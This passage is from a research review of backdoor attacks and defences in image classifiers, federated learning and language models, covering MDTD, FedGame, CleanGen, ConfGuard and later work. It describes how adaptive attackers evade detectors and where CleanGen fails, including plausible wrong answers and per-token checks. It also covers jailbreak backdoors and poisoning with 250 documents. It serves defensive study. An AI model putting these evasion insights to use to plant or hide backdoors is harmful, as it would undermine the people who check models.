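Rajabi and colleagues score detectors by the harmonic mean of the share of trigger inputs caught and the share of clean inputs let through. With the several-step search, MDTD scored 0.77 to 0.93 on CIFAR-10, 0.91 to 1.00 on four graph datasets and about 0.80 on speech. STRIP, used here as its designers intended, scored 0.81 to 0.84 on CIFAR-10. A detector based on image frequencies beat MDTD on photographs of house numbers, scoring 0.99 against 0.86 to 0.94, but it needs the entire training set. MDTD did worst on photographs of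 flowers, catching only 4% of images with the white square. The researchers suggest that white flowers in the clean images made them hard to tell apart from images with the square.

### What evasion costs the attacker

Rajabi and colleagues also tested attackers who know how MDTD works. One attack retrains the model so that clean inputs move away from the decision boundary and no longer stand out from trigger inputs. On CIFAR-10, a mild version left clean accuracy near 80% and MDTD's scores between 0.74 and 0.93. A stronger version cut the scores to between 0.42 and 0.85, but clean accuracy fell to between 27% and 40%. The researchers conclude that an attacker who pushes detection below 60% also reduces clean accuracy to below 50%, which would lead a user to reject the model.

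That conclusion holds for this attack on images, but not for every result in the paper. On speech, the same approach lowered MDTD's score for one of two triggers from 0.80 to 0.69, while clean accuracy stayed near 94% and attack success near 100%. A second attack on CIFAR-10 moved trigger inputs closer to the boundary instead. For the white square, MDTD's score fell from 0.77 to 0.16, with clean accuracy still at 80% and attack success at 71%. Rajabi and colleagues consider the attack impractical because its success rate drops, but a backdoor that works seven times in ten would still be dangerous in a car that reads road signs. For the other five triggers, the scores stayed between 0.69 and 0.93. Evading MDTD therefore often makes the attack less effective, but sometimes leaves it effective enough to use.

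They also argue that a user can restore detection by remeasuring the clean distances on the altered model. Their evidence comes from models that weren't built to evade MDTD, so this is a reasonable expectation rather than a measured result.

The defender still does better here than in the detection game, mainly because of the information each defence uses. The indistinguishability theorem assumes that an attacker can imitate a clean model on random inputs without weakening the backdoor. FedGame's score is one minus the attack success rate of the recovered trigger, so if that trigger is recovered accurately, a compromised client can raise its score only by weakening the backdoor. MDTD, like any input detector, has access to the trigger itself, and a trigger strong enough to work reliably also tends to push the input away from the decision boundary.

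In the group's 2024 experiments, the side that moved last usually did better. The FedGame server moves last in every round because it recovers the trigger after the updates arrive. It can also correct in later rounds what it missed earlier.

### Where the two defences stand now

Later work has raised doubts about trigger recovery, which FedGame depends on. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes acceptable results in more than half of a research programme's test rounds, but triggers were hard to recover when several led to the same label or when they resembled ordinary data.

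Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) found in *SoK* that some split triggers survive a repair based on Neural Cleanse better than complete triggers do, keeping 23 points more attack success on CIFAR-10. They also audited 15 papers that test against split triggers, including FedGame, and found that none checks whether a single piece still activates the backdoor. In their own experiments on models trained on pieces, the best single piece reached a median of 86% of the full trigger's success rate. FedGame's 8.8% on CIFAR-10 therefore applies only to the complete trigger.

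FedGame also needs a server that sees every client's update. Biswas and colleagues point out that it therefore can't be used where participants train without a server. This requirement would also rule out secure aggregation, a privacy technique that reveals only the combined update. In Biswas and colleagues' own system, ARGUS, participants recover triggers separately and compare them with their neighbours'. The comparison helps because a client whose data come mostly from one class can look as if it has a backdoor, but only real triggers look alike to different neighbours. When participants relied on their own recovery alone, they rejected too many honest updates and accuracy dropped sharply. FedGame's server has no such cross-check, although its tests with unevenly spread data showed little extra loss.

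A successor, FedBBA, keeps the idea of weighting clients in a min-max game but drops trigger recovery (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*). The server weights clients by their reputation and by how unusual their updates look. The attacker's gain from a client is roughly proportional to (R + θ − sρ)ρ, where R is the client's reputation, θ a constant, s the defence's sensitivity and ρ the poisoned fraction. This gain is largest at ρ = (R + θ)/(2s), so the attacker should poison less when the defence is more sensitive. The server's best choice is the highest sensitivity allowed, because the game has no penalty for distrusting honest clients. Attack success was between 1.1% and 11% with up to 30% of participants malicious, but Wehbi and colleagues did not compare FedBBA with FedGame.

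*SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that selected defences did much worse than published when retested on harder data and against adaptive attackers. FedGame's near-perfect results are probably optimistic too, because they come from two small image datasets and from attackers who didn't try to disrupt trigger recovery. In *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), attackers with full information broke the federated defences tested while controlling at most four of 20 clients. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) reports that in network intrusion detection, defences based on trust in clients make backdoors harder to plant but can't prevent them without knowledge of the trigger. FedGame tries to acquire that knowledge, so recovering the trigger accurately is especially important.

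MDTD's main limitation is that it needs a model with fixed classes, because it measures an input's distance to the border between them. Rajabi and colleagues left extending it to models that generate text as an open problem. Researchers have since applied input detectors to models that take actions. *IDEA* (2026), for example, adapts 13 existing detectors to a model that operates phone apps.

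## From image classifiers to language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one to add to the text. Neural Cleanse and MDTD don't fit this process because both need a fixed set of labels. A backdoor that makes a chatbot praise a brand, disparage a politician or help with a crime can do so in many different wordings, so the defender has no single target output to look for.

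Planting a backdoor in a language model may also take little data. OODA Loop's *Researchers find just 250 malicious documents can leave LLMs vulnerable to backdoors* quotes a study involving the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In that study, 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model had over 20 times as much training data. This fits the claim in both *Game of Trojans* papers that a small number of poisoned examples is enough. But the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and a more complex one might need more data.

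### How CleanGen works

Poovendran's group responded with a defence that examines tokens instead of finished answers. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, start from the observation that a trigger makes a backdoored model give the attacker's words a very high probability, while a model without that backdoor finds the same words unlikely. Like MDTD, CleanGen operates while the model is in use, but it corrects the answer instead of rejecting the input. It needs a second language model, called the reference model, and works as follows:

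1. The suspect model takes the user's prompt and proposes the next four tokens.
2. The reference model takes the same prompt and the proposed tokens, and calculates the probability it would have given to each.
3. CleanGen divides the suspect model's probability for each token by the reference model's. The result is the suspicion score, s = P / P_ref.
4. CleanGen keeps the tokens before the first one that scores 20 or more. It discards that token and everything after it, and the reference model chooses a replacement.
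5. The suspect model continues from the corrected text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

Suppose a user asks where to eat, and a backdoor favours a chain called BurgerCo. The suspect model proposes "Try BurgerCo on Main". It gives "Try" a probability of 0.50 and the reference model gives it 0.25, so s = 2 and CleanGen keeps the word. The suspect model gives "BurgerCo" a probability of 0.90 and the reference model gives it 0.01, so s = 90 and CleanGen drops "BurgerCo on Main". The reference model then supplies "the", and the suspect model continues from "Try the". CleanGen usually keeps words that are likely for ordinary grammatical reasons, because both models give them a high probability.

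Proposing several tokens at once saves time, since the reference model can score all of them in one pass. Proposing too many wastes time, because the suspect model has to redo everything after a rejected token. Li, Xu and colleagues assume that each token has the same independent chance q of rejection. If a pass through either model takes equally long, the time per token, compared with having no defence, is

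(k + 1) · q / (1 − (1 − q)ᵏ),

where k is the number of tokens proposed at once. With their estimate of q = 0.089, the lowest value is 1.43, at k = 4. In their measurements four was also the best choice, and generation took 1.30 times as long on average.

### How CleanGen performed

Li, Xu and colleagues tested CleanGen on five existing backdoors in models with about seven billion parameters. They measured general quality with MT-bench, a set of questions whose answers are scored out of ten by another language model. The table compares CleanGen with fine-pruning, which removes some of a model's weights and retrains the rest on clean data.

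| What the backdoor does | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, fine-pruning | Attack success, CleanGen | MT-bench, no defence | MT-bench, fine-pruning | MT-bench, CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disparages a politician | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 5.08 | 4.20 | 5.11 |
| Adds a line to computer code | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0 | 5.02 | 4.16 | 5.14 |
| Mentions a fast-food brand | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 6.10 | 3.76 | 6.09 |
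| Answers harmful requests later in a chat | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 6.31 | 4.70 | 6.30 |
| Answers harmful requests at once | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 5.81 | 4.03 | 5.77 |

Fine-pruning worked about as well as CleanGen against some of the backdoors, but made the models much worse at ordinary tasks. CleanGen barely changed the MT-bench scores and replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens in answers to ordinary questions.

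Another comparison shows that a second model doesn't help unless it can override the first model's output. In speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up language models, one model drafts tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. When the reference model drafted the tokens and the backdoored model was the main model, attack success stayed between 0.38 and 0.85 for four of the five backdoors.

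CleanGen requires both models to use the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, so that their probabilities refer to the same units. The reference model can contain a backdoor, but not one from the same attacker. When Li, Xu and colleagues used reference models that other attackers had backdoored, attack success was at most 0.05, presumably because a model compromised by one attacker still assigns low probability to another's favoured words. Results changed little across thresholds from 5 to 50 or between reference models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

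The paper doesn't report how well the reference model performs alone, which matters because a user with a trustworthy model could use it instead. Li, Xu and colleagues describe the reference model as less capable than the suspect model, so keeping most of the suspect model's tokens should preserve quality. But when the reference was a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the first backdoored model's MT-bench score rose from 5.08 to 5.46, so some of the quality may come from the reference model.

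They also don't test an attacker who adapts to CleanGen, since all five backdoors were designed without it in mind. This is a large gap for a group whose other work concerns attackers who know the defence.

### The link to the detection game

CleanGen's score is closely related to the best detector in the *Game of Trojans* papers. That detector estimates the probability that an output came from the clean model as h* = q_C / (q_T + q_C). If P stands for the backdoored distribution q_T and P_ref for the clean distribution q_C, this becomes

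h* = P_ref / (P + P_ref) = 1 / (1 + s).

Replacing tokens with a score of 20 or more is therefore the same as replacing those for which h* is at most 1/21, or about 5%. Both methods use the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. This connection follows from the two formulas but does not appear in the CleanGen paper. That paper contains no explicit game and doesn't cite the *Game of Trojans* papers. *BadChain*, the group's other paper on language-model backdoors, has no explicit game either.

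The theorem that the attacker wins doesn't apply to CleanGen. It concerns random inputs, on which an attacker can imitate a clean model and still keep the backdoor. CleanGen compares the suspect model with a clean reference model on the user's prompt, including any trigger. If the two matched on that prompt, the suspect model would produce the attacker's text no more often than the reference model does, so the backdoor would have no effect. The defender in the game of Christiano and colleagues can also receive the triggered input, but has no reference model for comparison.

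The threshold of 20 constrains an attacker more when the attacker's words are unusual. If the reference model gives a brand name a probability of 0.1%, CleanGen will replace the name unless the backdoored model gives it less than 2%, in which case it will seldom appear. But s can reach 20 only when P_ref is 5% or less, because a probability can't exceed 1. If the reference model gives a wrong answer a 10% probability, CleanGen will accept that answer even if the suspect model gives it 100%. The method should therefore work well against strange text but poorly against plausible mistakes.

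CleanGen also checks each token separately. Ten tokens that each score 2 would all pass, although together they are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable under the suspect model as under the reference model. A defender could combine the scores, much as the detector in the game benefits from collecting more outputs. But two clean models also disagree about many tokens because they differ in training and size, and those disagreements would add up too.

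### Later tests of CleanGen

The group doesn't appear to have published another paper on language-model backdoors in 2025 or 2026. The later evidence on CleanGen comes from other researchers, and most of it fits the pattern expected from the threshold.

The clearest case is *Merge Hijacking* (2025), a study of backdoors that survive when someone combines several language models into one. CleanGen cut attack success to 0 when the backdoor produced fixed text unrelated to the task, but about 70% of attacks still succeeded when the backdoor made the model give the wrong label in a classification task. A wrong label is an ordinary word in such a task, and a reference model may well give it a probability above 5%.

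CleanGen also lowered ordinary accuracy in that study by between 5 and 28 percentage points, whereas MT-bench scores had held steady in the original tests. The study's reference model was trained to classify news articles, which may have made it unsuitable for the other tasks. A well-matched reference model seems to matter a great deal. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave CleanGen a trusted reference model suited to the same task, and it cut attack success to 0 in three settings against a backdoor without a fixed trigger phrase.

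*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared six defences on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. CleanGen worked best against backdoors that make the model refuse harmless requests, reducing average attack success from 84% to 0.1%. Refusals tend to use stock phrases to which a reference model would assign a very low probability after a harmless question.

Jailbreak backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests, were harder to stop. Attacks still succeeded 42% of the time with CleanGen, compared with 83% to 86% with the other five defences. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives two figures for attack success without a defence. The table of defences lists 96%, but its entries match those for another task elsewhere in the paper, where the jailbreak figure is 84%. If 84% is correct, CleanGen halved the success rate and the other defences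 had almost no effect.

The remaining 42% also overstates the effect the trigger still has, because the same backdoored models complied with 33% of harmful requests without the trigger, and the original model complied with 21%. A reference model that sometimes complies will assign a fair probability to the opening words of a compliant answer, which would keep those words' suspicion scores low.

Biased answers are another open-ended target, and CleanGen handled them better than the threshold alone would suggest. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that CleanGen brought the tone of answers closer to normal than CROW did, and attributes this to CleanGen's use of a second model. CROW is a defence that retrains a model to keep its inner layers consistent with one another.

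Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfGuard*, turned CleanGen into an input detector by flagging any input for which the suspect model's normal answer differed enough from the one CleanGen produced. On three datasets, this caught on average 94%, 71% and 80% of the inputs with triggers, with false-alarm rates of 16%, 2% and 54%. They suggest that the 54% rate arose because the two models disagreed about clean questions.

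As with the conversion of STRIP into a model detector, these figures are little evidence of how well CleanGen works in its intended use, because it can reword a harmless answer without making it worse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured a delay of 2.4 times the normal response time, compared with 1.3 in the original paper, probably because their converted version needs both answers. They are right that the need for a matching tokenizer is a practical obstacle, but their statement that CleanGen needs a completely clean reference model conflicts with the original tests, in which compromised reference models also worked.

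### Language-model backdoor defences in 2026

An attacker can also insert a backdoor through the prompt, without access to training data or weights. Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, including Poovendran, Ramasubramanian and Bo Li, demonstrated this in *BadChain* (2024) by tampering with the worked examples that show a model how to reason. The two defences they tried, both based on shuffling, did not stop the attack. CleanGen may not help either, because it gives both models the same prompt, and the reference model might also follow the altered examples.

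In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that detecting a backdoor in a whole language model is still an unsolved problem. They attribute the difficulty to the number of possible text inputs and to triggers made of abstract ideas or the context of a conversation. They also consider removing a known backdoor completely without damaging the model an unsolved problem.

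Their experiments show how much a detector's score can depend on the backdoor's strength. In one test round, the four best detectors each reached an AUC of 1 on language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On a set that included 12 models with weaker backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors reduced the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. But the result matters because an attacker may not need a reliable backdoor if the trigger gets many chances to work. Attackers who evaded MDTD faced a similar trade-off.

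Access to a model's internals gives defenders more information. Reese and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activity of single layers to recognise when a backdoor was active, and the best layer gave an average AUC of 0.94. This supports the 2022 *Game of Trojans* paper's suggestion that defenders examine inner layers. However, these classifiers learned from examples containing the trigger, which defenders usually don't have.

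Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for the trigger without such examples. Backdoored models tend to memorise the data that planted the backdoor, and they reproduce fragments of it when prompted with the markers that normally frame a conversation. The scanner collects these fragments and searches them for possible triggers. It ranks the candidates by whether they draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make the output much less varied. The search doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because partial versions often activate the backdoor too.

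Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. The scanner needs the model's weights, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Open-ended behaviour, such as writing insecure code, is harder to trace to a trigger.

ConfGuard, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose as an alternative to CleanGen, also benefits when a backdoor produces a fixed response. It flags an answer when ten consecutive tokens each have a probability above 99%, a sign that the model is reproducing memorised text. On a Llama model, it caught 97% to 99% of triggered inputs on average, with average false-alarm rates of 2% to 8%. It needed no reference model and added almost no time. But the attacks in these tests all used a fixed target text. A backdoor that expresses the same idea in different words each time would probably produce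 fewer long runs of near-certain tokens.

The most recent results concern jailbreak backdoors in LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that specialise a language model for a task. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is designed for a user who trusts the original model but not someone else's adapter. Like CleanGen, the method uses a trusted model for comparison, but it compares internal activity instead of token probabilities. For each of the last eight layers, it subtracts the average activity on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, which gives a direction associated with refusal. While the adapted model generates text, the method pushes its activity along the original model's refusal direction, with a smaller correction for the adapter.

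Across three models, attack success averaged 74% to 78% without a defence and 72% to 80% with three older defences, so those defences had almost no effect. LoRA-Patch reduced it to between 39% and 50%, but also lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by one to two percentage points. Huo and colleagues did not compare LoRA-Patch with CleanGen, although a user in this position already has a suitable reference model for CleanGen in the original model without the adapter.
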